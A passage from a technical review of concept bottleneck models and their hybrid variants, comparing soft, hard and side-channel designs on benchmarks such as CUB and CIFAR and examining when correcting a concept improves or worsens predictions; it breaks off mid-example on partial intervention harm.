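Here **c̄**⁺ is the same for all images, **r**⁺(*x*) comes from the image, and H(*p*) is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits. The "absent" vector has the same form. A probability of 0.99 keeps 92% of the image-dependent part, 0.90 keeps 53%, 0.70 keeps 12% and 0.50 keeps none. The design relies on concept predictions being less certain for unfamiliar images, as they were for the noisy birds. The probabilities are calibrated after training to better reflect uncertainty.

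Three features of the training prepare the model to do without the image-dependent part:

- An extra loss term measures the label error when the model uses only the fixed vectors, chosen by the true concepts. This pushes the fixed vectors to predict the label as well as they can alone.
- The model randomly drops image-dependent parts. In use, it averages its predictions over 50 such random selections.
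- It also makes random interventions, as a CEM does.

The user sees *p*, as in a CEM, and a correction replaces *p* in the mixing step. The chosen vector keeps its image-dependent part, scaled down more the less certain the model originally was about the concept. Correcting a concept the model was unsure about therefore inserts nearly the same vector for every image. Most of the image-dependent part remains when the model was confident, so a confident mistake on a strange image can still pass on corrupted information after the correction.

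Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on CUB with a random quarter of the concepts and averaged three runs. MixCEM classified 74.5% of birds correctly, a CEM 74.4% and an ordinary soft CBM 56.5%. When they added noise to 5% of the pixels, accuracy without corrections fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. The fixed vectors matter more once a user makes corrections. On noisy animal photographs, with a tenth of the concepts available, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 points higher than the CEM's.

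### Unnamed units beside the concepts

A simpler hybrid keeps each concept as one number and adds unnamed numbers, called the residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) describes the general form, in which the model maps an image to concepts and a residual and predicts the label from both. An ordinary CBM is the special case with no residual.

In a hybrid CBM, the unnamed units sit in the same layer as the concepts. For the cats and dogs, the layer might hold 0.9 for "fur", 0.9 for "tail", and a third number that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The user sees the two named scores. A correction overwrites one of them and leaves the third number unchanged.

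In the same test on CUB with a quarter of the concepts, a hybrid CBM reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the ordinary CBM. Adding unnamed units therefore produced most of the accuracy gain seen with the CEM.

In this design, an unnamed unit can encode the same information as a named one. If an unnamed unit also encodes red wings, correcting "red wing" leaves that second copy unchanged. Researchers disagree about how correctable such a model remains. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the right training loss solves the problem. Marcou and colleagues instead change the architecture to model named and unnamed values jointly, so that correcting a concept also updates the unnamed values.

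The extra information in a CEM also differs in content from that in a hybrid CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues trained both on 28 of CUB's 112 concepts, with 448 numbers in each bottleneck, then used a simple classifier to predict the other 84 concepts from each bottleneck. It was 94.3% accurate with the CEM and 91.8% with the hybrid. Always answering "absent" would score about 90%, since most concepts are absent from most birds, so the gap is larger than it looks. They read the result as evidence that CEM vectors are more interpretable. It also means that vectors named after 28 concepts carry information about many others.

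### A residual added at the end

Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the two routes apart until the last step. Their hybrid post-hoc CBM adds two scores for each class:

score = *g*(concept activations) + *r*(image embedding)

One hybrid method first fits a linear predictor, *g*, to the concept activations and freezes it. It then fits a second linear predictor, *r*, to correct *g*'s errors. The user sees the concept activations and the weight of each one in *g*. Because *g* is frozen, removing *r* restores the concept-only model exactly.

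Correcting a concept changes *g*'s contribution but not *r*'s. Suppose a hybrid model labels a skin lesion "malignant" when the sum of its concept score and residual is positive, and for one lesion these are −0.3 and −1.2. A dermatologist notices a blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma, and marks it as present, which raises the concept score by 0.9 to 0.6. That would change the label to "malignant" in the concept-only model, but the hybrid's total is −0.6, so its label stays "benign".

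The correction moves the total by 0.9 whatever the residual is, so the residual should not make corrections systematically stronger or weaker. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on datasets where post-hoc CBMs had responded poorly to corrections. Adding the residual slightly improved predictions but did not significantly change how steeply accuracy rose as users corrected more concepts.

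Over ten runs on CIFAR-100, with 170 concepts and CLIP embeddings, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.0% for the concept-only model, 68.0% for the hybrid and 70.1% for the original network. The residual recovered 16 of the 18 percentage points that the concept-only model lost. They report that it mainly changed predictions that the concept score had got wrong and left confident predictions unchanged, but warn that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient.

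*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) generalizes the order of fitting into a rule that information and training gradients may pass from the interpretable part to the residual, but never the other way. Freezing *g* before fitting *r* satisfies this rule, but training a hybrid CBM jointly breaks it because the unnamed units affect the weights the concepts receive.

Language models can use a residual too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose internal state is the sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. When the model was trained without the residual, concepts accounted for its whole state. But its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the designers kept the residual.

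### A side-channel that can be averaged out

Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel of unnamed yes-or-no values, *z*, to a hard CBM. They used 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The model predicts both the concepts and *z* from the input, then averages the label prediction over samples of both. The user can inspect the concept probabilities and the unnamed values. If an unnamed value turns out to match a human concept, a designer can add it to the concept list. Correcting a concept sets it to its true value and leaves *z* unchanged.

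Some uses require an explanation from the named concepts alone. The user cannot simply delete *z*, because the label predictor needs a value for it. Havasi and colleagues instead draw *z* from the values that usually accompany the concepts, without looking at the image again:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ average of *p*(*y* | *c*, *z*), with *c* drawn from *p*(*c* | *x*) and *z* from *p*(*z* | *c*)

A small network learns *p*(*z* | *c*) after the main training. Suppose *z* is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, which are equally common. When the model predicts *z* from the image, it labels every animal correctly. If it instead draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *c*), every animal gets a 0.5 probability of being a cat, because half the animals with fur and a tail have *z* = 1, and the named concepts don't allow a better estimate.

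Comparing the two modes also gives an estimate of the completeness score, I(*y*; *c*) / I(*y*; *c*, *x*):

completeness ≈ [H(*y*) + mean log *p*(true label without the side-channel)] / [H(*y*) + mean log *p*(true label with it)]

For the cats and dogs, H(*y*) is 1 bit. The mean log-probability is −1 without the side-channel and 0 with it, so the score is (1 − 1) / (1 + 0) = 0. A low score means the side-channel supplies much of the information about the label and the concept list lacks something important.

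Havasi and colleagues tested this by training models on both datasets with increasing numbers of concept groups. The models matched the label accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM with the same concepts when the side-channel was in use, and that of a hard CBM trained without one when the side-channel was averaged out. The completeness score rose towards 1 as they added groups.

On CUB, the score reached 1 while the accuracy from true concepts was still rising. The score only measures whether the image adds information to the concepts, and a concept can contain information that the image lacks. For example, if the bird's belly is out of view, its labelled colour may identify a species that can't be identified from the photograph.

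### Soft splits at the ends of a tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's two-stage trees use probabilities only where yes-or-no concepts do not fully separate the classes, so a user can see each point where the tree uses this extra information. In one example, the yes-or-no tree cannot separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second stage checks the probability of "solid breast pattern" and predicts "red-bellied" if it is below 70%.

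Two restrictions ensure that such a split uses extra information. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so the second cannot gain merely by making smaller groups. The second tree also receives probabilities only for concepts already used on the path to that group. All training birds in the group have the same true values for those concepts, so only differences in their probabilities can separate them.

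The user sees a path of yes-or-no answers, followed by any thresholds on probabilities, with each threshold's leakage shown in bits. She can stop before the thresholds and accept the most common species among the examples that share those answers.

The effect of a correction depends on whether it changes an answer on the path. Changing a "yes" to a "no" moves the bird to another branch of the first tree. Confirming a "yes" keeps the bird on the same path but replaces a probability such as 0.60 with 1. If both woodpeckers have a "yes" for the breast pattern, confirming it puts both above the 70% threshold, and the model classifies both as "red-headed". A user who has confirmed a concept should therefore ignore later thresholds on it.

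Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured label accuracy on CUB with 45 of the 112 concepts. The yes-or-no tree reached 46.5%, the extended tree 47.4%, and a tree that used probabilities throughout 55.6%. Using probabilities only at the ends of paths therefore added 0.9 percentage points, about a tenth of the gain from using them throughout.

The gain can be larger for some groups. On a task with the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, the extension raised accuracy in one group from 45% to 58%, with 0.23 bits of leakage. When the probabilities came from a jointly trained concept predictor, accuracy in that group was 81% and leakage was 0.97 bits.

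### What the visible scores leave out

When a hybrid model uses information beyond the visible scores, the scores do not fully explain its predictions, as Saralajew and colleagues showed in their audit of a CEM. A user cannot tell from the scores which predictions depended on that information.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much any hybrid's predictions depend on its side-channel, which can be a CEM's vectors, a residual or unnamed units. The method replaces the side-channel's content for each image with draws from the distribution of that content over the whole training set. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of test cases in which the predicted label stays the same. A score of 60% means that 40% of predictions change when the model loses the side-channel's information about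 the image.

They object that Havasi and colleagues' completeness score can be high even when a model relies heavily on its side-channel. Suppose an unnamed value copies "red wing" and the label predictor uses only the copy. Drawing that value from *p*(*z* | *c*) restores the copy, so both modes predict equally well and the completeness score stays high. Yet correcting "red wing" has no effect while the side-channel is in use. SIS detects the dependence because it replaces the copy with values from unrelated images.

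Unnamed units can leave a prediction unexplained even when the label predictor is readable. If one of them encodes the label itself, a linear layer will put a large weight on that unit, and the weight won't explain the prediction. A linear layer can need unnamed units even when the concepts are complete. For example, it cannot compute "exactly one of two concepts is present" from the two concepts alone, but it can if unnamed units encode "only the first" and "only the second".

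Debot and Marra found that hybrids trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts determine the answer and some label predictors were flexible enough to compute it. They then added a training penalty for differences between predictions made with and without the side-channel's information about the image. With this penalty, models with flexible label predictors learned to add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the side-channel, but not both.

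The penalty reduced accuracy much less on photographs of celebrities, from 84.94% to 84.75%, when a linear model predicted whether a person was young. Without the penalty, many of the model's largest weights belonged to unnamed units, but adding it shifted the large weights to concepts such as "gray hair".

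## Which form predicts best, before and after corrections?

Soft and hard CBMs differ in label accuracy by little more than a percentage point when they share an image network, a training regime and a label predictor. Published comparisons often show larger gaps, in both directions, because most change several of these factors at once.

### The 2022 comparison

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard CBMs on bird photographs (CUB) and hospital records. "All right" is the share of cases where the model predicted every concept correctly, and λ is the weight on concept errors in joint training.

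| Model | Passes through the bird data | Birds: all right | Birds: label | Hospital: all right | Hospital: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 60 | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 60 | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 60 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 60 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 60 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
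| Hard | 150 | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 200 | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

On birds, the best soft joint model identified more species than the hard model but got all 112 concepts right far less often. Havasi and colleagues attribute the poorer concept predictions to leakage. Leakage cannot explain the soft independent model's score, because its concept predictor never learns from the label and minimises the same loss as the hard model's. The two should predict concepts equally well, yet the soft independent model scores 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. The likely cause is training time, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the bird data and the soft models for 60. On the hospital records, where all these models trained for 20 passes, the soft independent and hard models both score 38.7%.

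Leakage better explains the drop between the joint models. When λ fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of photographs with every concept right fell from 47.9% to 0.1%, while label accuracy hardly changed. But this measure is strict, since a model that got each of 112 concepts right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in only 0.1% of photographs.

The label predictors also differed on birds, where the soft models used a linear predictor and the hard models used a two-layer network. A linear predictor can identify every species from the true concepts by counting how many match each species' profile. But the extra layer may help when some predicted concepts are wrong, so the bird results do not isolate the effect of the activations.

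The hospital results come closer, because every model there used a two-layer label predictor. The soft independent and hard models differ only in how they predict. The soft model passes on probabilities and scores 45.9%, while the hard model averages over yes-or-no combinations and scores 46.6%. Training the label predictor on the concept predictor's outputs made a larger difference, raising the soft model to 47.6% under sequential training and 48.0% under joint training.

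### One image network for every model

Park held much more constant across its models. For each dataset, all the models use the same image network and train it together with the concept and label layers. Park tried the same concept-loss weights, learning rates and dropout rates for the soft, hard and stochastic models as for the latent class model. The latent class model has a linear label predictor. Park describes this as the usual choice for a CBM, which implies that the baselines have one too.

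| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 67.5% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Hard | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Stochastic, one matrix for all images | 67.7% | 70.1% | 39.8% |
| Stochastic, one matrix per image | 69.9% | 70.9% | 38.2% |
| Energy-based | 69.7% | 71.6% | 37.6% |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | 69.6% | 70.8% | 42.4% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% |

On CUB, the gap between the soft and hard models is 0.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either model. On CIFAR-100 it is 1.3 points, which is larger than that variation.

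Park also trains the hard baseline jointly, like the soft one, whereas Havasi and colleagues trained their hard model independently. This joint training, along with the matched label predictors and image networks, probably explains much of why the gap is so small.

Models that represent dependence between concepts usually did better than the plain hard CBM. To isolate the effect, Park varied only the number of profiles in the latent class model. With one profile, which makes the concepts independent, label accuracy was 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on CIFAR-100. Ten profiles raised it to 70.8% and 38.6%, and 200 profiles added only another 0.4 and 1.6 points.

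### What calibration and joint likelihood add

Two models that predict the label equally well can differ in how far a user can trust their concept probabilities. Park measures this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probabilities and how often the concepts are present.

A model can be well calibrated on each concept and still give combinations of concepts the wrong probabilities. Suppose a wing is either red or brown, each equally likely. A model that gives each colour a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on each. But if it treats the colours as independent, it gives "red and not brown" a probability of 0.25, while a joint model can give it the correct 0.5. The joint negative log-likelihood (NLL) reflects this difference. It is −log *p*(*c* | *x*), where *c* is the complete set of true concept values, and lower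 is better. The independent model scores 1.39 and the joint model 0.69.

| Model | Calibration error, CUB | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Joint NLL, CUB | Joint NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 2.4 | 4.2 | 16.5 | 316 |
| Hard | 2.4 | 4.2 | 16.6 | 317 |
| Stochastic, one matrix per image | 1.8 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 240 |
| Latent class | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 225 |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | 3.1 | 7.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
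| Energy-based | 3.1 | 12.1 | Not reported | Not reported |

An NLL of 16.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 16 million for the correct combination of all 112 bird concepts. The stochastic model's 9.2 corresponds to about one in 10,000, and the latent class model's 1.2 to about three in 10. This last probability is so high largely because CUB's concept labels are assigned by species. On the CIFAR datasets, the concept labels come from CLIP, so the calibration error measures agreement with CLIP rather than with what a person would see in the image.

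Better concept probabilities do not always produce better labels. On CIFAR-100, the stochastic model with one matrix per image has less than half the hard model's calibration error and a much better joint likelihood, but almost the same label accuracy (38.2% against 38.0%). The CEM has the highest label accuracy on that dataset but a larger calibration error than either model.

### How many yes-or-no concepts does it take?

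A yes-or-no activation carries at most one bit, so a model may need more of them than continuous activations to reach the same accuracy. *AnyBottle* tested this by building each bottleneck twice, once with binary activations and once with continuous ones. The method draws unnamed visual patterns from a large pool and adds them to the bottleneck one at a time to imitate an ordinary classifier, the teacher. It stops when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves. The gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, each averaged over the classes, in percentage points.

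| Dataset | Concepts, binary | Concepts, continuous | Gap, binary | Gap, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

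The binary version needed two to three times as many concepts on Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Flowers-102. A user of the binary Flowers-102 model would have 335 concepts to name and check instead of 166. On the other three datasets, the difference was within or close to the variation between runs.

On dog breeds, the binary version was more accurate, but it used more than twice as many concepts. Because the method chooses a separate set of concepts for each version, the test does not show which is more accurate with the same number. It also cannot show why continuous values help. They may record real differences of degree, such as how pointed an ear is, or they may leak information about the label. Leakage can't be measured here because that requires true concept values, which these patterns don't have.

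The form of the activations had no consistent effect on how recognisable the concepts were. *AnyBottle* scores each concept by the similarity in meaning of the image regions that activate it most strongly. Continuous activations scored higher on four datasets and binary ones on two, mostly by small margins.

### After corrections

Havasi and colleagues then replaced groups of predicted concepts with their true values. The soft sequential and joint models quickly became less accurate, and they still misclassified cases after every concept was correct. The hard models and the soft independent model improved. In this experiment, then, whether corrections helped depended on the training regime, which also mattered in Koh and colleagues' tests on birds.

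Galliamov and colleagues compared soft, hard and "compressed" activations, the last trained with their penalty on information about the input. They corrected groups of concepts in random order on CUB and the AwA2 animal photographs, and averaged five repetitions. The soft joint model's accuracy dipped partway through the corrections. Hard models started lower and gained little from the first few corrections but eventually reached high accuracy, which Galliamov and colleagues attribute partly to independent training. They report that the compressed models improved with every additional group corrected.

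Averaged over the series of corrections, the soft joint model's accuracy was 54.4% on CUB, compared with 65.6% and 64.6% for the compressed models trained with the two versions of the penalty. On AwA2, the figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 92.2%. The CUB values are puzzling because the compressed models scored about 73% before any correction, and their average could not be about 65% if accuracy rose with each corrected group. The order of the models is therefore more reliable evidence than the values.

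The compressed models' advantage also depended on meaningful concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones, the average fell to 32.1% for the ordinary model and to 30.5% and 29.3% for the compressed models.

Park's results show that soft joint models can also respond well. In a test with 30% of the training concept labels removed, Park corrected the most uncertain concepts first and averaged label accuracy over the series:

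| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 95.9% | 81.3% | 45.8% |
| Hard, joint | 95.9% | 81.7% | 45.0% |
| Stochastic, one matrix per image | 97.8% | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Latent class | 99.2% | 83.9% | 49.9% |

The soft model started at 67.4% on CUB, so it gained as much from corrections as the hard one. With corrections, soft joint models got worse in one study, dipped in another and improved in a third. The studies used different image networks and correction orders, and may also have used different concept-loss weights, so the cause is unknown. Knowing that a model is soft and jointly trained is not enough for a designer to predict how it will respond to corrections.

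The accuracy of hybrids varies just as much. Park's CEM averaged 87.5% over a series of corrections on CUB, below the hard CBM's 96.0%, but Park trained it without the random interventions that its inventors recommend. Computing its concept probabilities from latent class profiles raised the average to 99.3%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this combination averaged 87.2% and 53.3%, the best results in Park's main experiments. When a user corrects one concept, the combined model also updates the probabilities of the others, which changes the vectors the label predictor receives.

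Havasi and colleagues also tested whether a side-channel of unnamed values makes corrections useless by encoding the label itself, and in their experiments it did not. On the hospital records, models trained with a side-channel and only some of the concepts responded to corrections exactly as well as a model trained on all of them. On birds, corrections were less effective with only one or two groups of concepts, but this difference soon disappeared as the number of groups grew.

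### Do the activations depend on the right part of the image?

Accuracy does not show whether a concept predictor uses the right evidence. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured this and several other properties in six supervised CBMs, all built on the same type of image network, ResNet-50. It used CUB and two sets of photographs with outlines of object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

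| Model | Group | CUB label | PartImageNet label | Pascal-Part label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| Stochastic, one matrix per image | Hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| Stochastic, one matrix for all images | Hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Ordinary CBM | Soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Concept embedding (CEM) | Soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Minimal CBM | Soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
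| Standard network, no concepts | – | 73% | 77% | 89% |

All the hard models but none of the soft ones represent dependence between concepts, so the groups differ in more than the form of their activations. The comparison includes no plain hard CBM. On Pascal-Part, the hard models' accuracy ranges from 52% to 70%, which the form alone cannot explain. Alshami and colleagues suggest that hard models are also difficult to train.

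PartImageNet is a special case because it has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept values reaches only about 12% accuracy. The soft models reach 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the named concepts don't contain.

Alshami and colleagues measured grounding as the share of positive pixel contributions to each concept activation that fell inside the annotated part. On CUB, the shares ranged from 26% for the minimal CBM to 40% for the CEM, with the hard models in between. They were 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part, where the parts are small. The results also depend on how the pixel contributions are computed, as another method gave 53% to 68% on CUB and changed the order of the models. Neither form was consistently better grounded.

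A further test used synthetic birds with one attribute swapped for another, creating combinations that no CUB species has. The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and correctly marked the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. All six models did badly, which is consistent with them having memorised each species' fixed set of concepts.

Three other measures did separate the groups:

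- **Purity** is high when each annotated concept corresponds closely to one activation and much less closely to any other. The hard models scored higher on all three datasets.
- **Leakage**, measured as the extra information that each activation holds about the label (CTL), was almost zero in the hard models and higher in the soft ones.
- **Output completeness** describes how a model uses its concepts, not whether the concept list is sufficient. Alshami and colleagues removed concepts in order of their effect on the right label. On CUB, accuracy fell fastest in the hard models, which rely on a few important concepts. It fell slowest in the CEM on every dataset.

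On PartImageNet, the soft models predicted 98% to 99% of concept values correctly but still identified about six times as many labels as the true concepts allow. This result is a counterexample to Alshami and colleagues' suggestion that the soft models' high concept accuracy limits leakage. CTL, which examines one activation at a time, can understate such leakage.

They also combine three of the measures into an "intervention risk":

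risk = CTL + (1 − grounding) + (1 − purity)

The hard models generally had lower risk, while the soft models had higher label accuracy. The score is a rule of thumb that weights its three parts equally. It does not use results from corrections, so it cannot replace testing how accuracy changes when a user corrects the model.

### What else changes label accuracy?

Several choices unrelated to the form of the activations affect label accuracy more than the form does. The table shows the results when researchers varied these choices.

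| What changed | Model and dataset | Label accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the training data → 1,000 | Soft joint, CUB | 70.8% → 79.5% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 image network → Inception | Soft joint, CUB | 68.3% → 70.8% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| Small image network → frozen CLIP encoder | Hard, CIFAR-100 | 38.0% → 62.0% | Park |
| Concept-loss weight of 3 → 0.1 | Latent class, CIFAR-10 | 69.3% → 75.0% | Park |

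Galliamov and colleagues report 76.1% label accuracy for an autoregressive CBM after 200 training passes and 70.8% for a soft joint CBM after 100. With 1,000 passes, the soft model reached 79.5%, while its concept accuracy stayed at about 96%. The first comparison therefore does not show that the autoregressive model is better.

Changing only the concept-loss weight moved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.7 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of Park's seven models on that dataset. The latent class model scored 71.5% in the main comparison, close to its 71.2% with a weight of 1, but it reached 75.0% with a weight of 0.1. The main comparison therefore probably does not show every model at its best.

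The effect of the form may also depend on the training regime. Galliamov and colleagues list these accuracies for the ordinary models:

| Training | CUB, soft | CUB, hard | AwA2, soft | AwA2, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70.8% | 65.0% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Independent | 63.9% | 64.4% | 85.2% | 83.6% |

On the bird dataset, soft activations improved accuracy only under joint training, when the label loss can shape them. But the origin of the hard-activation figures is unclear, because Galliamov and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers and state in their appendix that they trained only soft models. Park's jointly trained models show a gap of 0.3 points on the same dataset, not 5.8.

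The share of concept labels available can also reverse a ranking. With all the labels for CUB, Park's latent class model beat the stochastic model with one matrix per image by 72.4% to 69.9%. With 70% of the labels missing, the stochastic model led by 67.3% to 65.6%. On CIFAR-100 with the CLIP encoder, the latent class model beat a label-free CBM by 65.5% to 64.8% with all the concept labels, but trailed it by 60.9% to 63.4% with only a tenth of them.

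## When does correcting a concept make the prediction worse?

Replacing a wrong concept value with the true one sometimes lowers label accuracy, as it did for some of Havasi and colleagues' soft CBMs. Most researchers blame leakage, because a correction also erases any extra information the activation held. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting more concepts in a photograph could increase the error of ordinary CBMs. Autoregressive and stochastic CBMs, which give the label predictor yes-or-no values, reduced the problem. In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether leakage is the cause.

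### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information from the image in some other way. This extra information can interfere with corrections, so the model needs a way to prevent that.

Suppose four equally common species differ only in wing colour and beak shape, and the concept list contains "red wing" but nothing about beaks. Espinosa Zarlenga divides a concept's representation into the part that a correction changes, *C̄*, and everything else, *R*. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

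- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainder holds all the information about the label that the image has and the true concepts lack. Here that is one bit, the shape of the beak.
- **Localisation:** I(*Y*; *C̄*<sub>*i*</sub> | *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Ĉ*<sub>−*i*</sub>) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*<sub>*i*</sub> | *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>), where −*i* means every concept except *i*. The part that a correction changes tells the label predictor as much as the true concept would.

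If *R* also contained a copy of the wing colour, localisation would fail. The true concept provides one bit of information about the species, but *C̄* would add nothing if the label predictor already received that copy. Correcting the wing colour might then leave the prediction unchanged.

To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

*L*<sub>int</sub> = average of *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)

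*L*<sub>int</sub> is the label loss when all concepts have their true values. In an ordinary soft CBM, setting every concept overwrites the whole bottleneck, so *L*<sub>int</sub> trains the label predictor on true concepts alone, as independent training does. In a hybrid, the unnamed values remain unchanged, and the label predictor learns to combine them with true concepts.

The link to sufficiency follows from the lowest value the loss can reach:

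H(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* | *C*)

Training cannot change H(*Y* | *C*), so it can lower the loss only by putting more of the information about *Y* that *C* lacks into *R*. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised and that the label predictor can represent the right probabilities.

The case for localisation is weaker, since nobody has a practical way to train for it directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. In one test, an ordinary network was trained with *L*<sub>int</sub> but no concept loss, and 22 of its units were overwritten with true concept values during training. Those units came to predict their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's label accuracy.

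### The test with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven of CUB's 28 concept groups (22 concepts) and trained a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units alongside them. The comparison model was an independently trained soft CBM, which has very little leakage.

| | Hybrid with *L*<sub>int</sub> | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

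The hybrid's accuracy rose further with corrections, and after several it exceeded the independent model's accuracy with all 22 concepts correct. Without *L*<sub>int</sub>, the same kind of hybrid hardly responded to corrections. Adding *L*<sub>int</sub> also restored the response to corrections in a joint model that uses logits and in a CEM trained without random interventions. Leakage therefore does not necessarily prevent corrections from working.

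Whether the concept set is complete also affects how well corrections work. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained the models on all 112 concepts, even the models that had stopped responding to corrections improved when corrected, though some only slightly.

Training with *L*<sub>int</sub> cannot preserve extra information that a correction overwrites. On animal photographs (AwA2) with only nine concepts, joint soft CBMs trained with *L*<sub>int</sub> were more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but the joint models' accuracy fell as corrections began.

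### Do matching weights make a model interpretable?

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights of the hybrid's and the independent model's label predictors, which were both linear and so had one weight per input for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs per species. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without *L*<sub>int</sub> shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would include, on average, about 0.05 of the independent model's top five. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why researchers who call the independent model interpretable shouldn't say the same of the hybrid.

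The overlap is good evidence that the hybrid ranks the named concepts much as the independent model does, but it provides little information about how much the other 517 inputs contribute. Five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, whereas 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 would add 50. The unnamed values also have no fixed range, so even a small weight can have a large effect.

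The accuracy figures show that the unnamed units contribute a great deal to the hybrid's predictions. The hybrid must be right on at least 25.7% of photographs that the independent model gets wrong, even though its concept predictions are no better.

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow the formula that produces the label, and representation-interpretable if the formula's inputs have a known meaning. Comparing the heaviest weights addresses the first kind, and their sidechannel independence score addresses the second. They also point out that a model can respond well to corrections while still depending heavily on unnamed information.

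Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain a label with an incomplete concept list. However, the independent model's prediction depends only on its 22 displayed values, so a user can reproduce it, including any mistakes, which she cannot do for the hybrid. Someone who mainly wants the right species has good reason to prefer the hybrid, but an auditor who must account for each decision would find its extra accuracy hard to explain.

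### Full and partial harm

Users rarely check every concept, but *L*<sub>int</sub> trains the model only for the case where they have. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the user checks only some of them.

They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts *S* as

harm(*S*) = R<sub>*S*</sub> − R<sub>∅</sub>

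where R<sub>*S*</sub> is the average label loss after the correction and R<sub>∅</sub> is the average loss before any correction. A positive value means that the correction made predictions worse on average. Harm is full when *S* contains every named concept and partial when it contains only some.

They also prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. In a medical version of their construction, a severity score adds 1 point for fever and 10 for sepsis. Each occurs in half of patients, independently, and only fever is on the concept list. The model has one unnamed value, which records whether its fever prediction differs from the patient's true sepsis status. The label predictor combines this value with the fever prediction to compute whether the patient has sepsis.

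Now take a patient who has both, but whose fever the model has missed:

| | Fever | Unnamed value | Sepsis, as worked out | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | No | "Different" | Yes | 10 | 11 |
| After the correction | Yes | "Different" | No | 1 | 11 |

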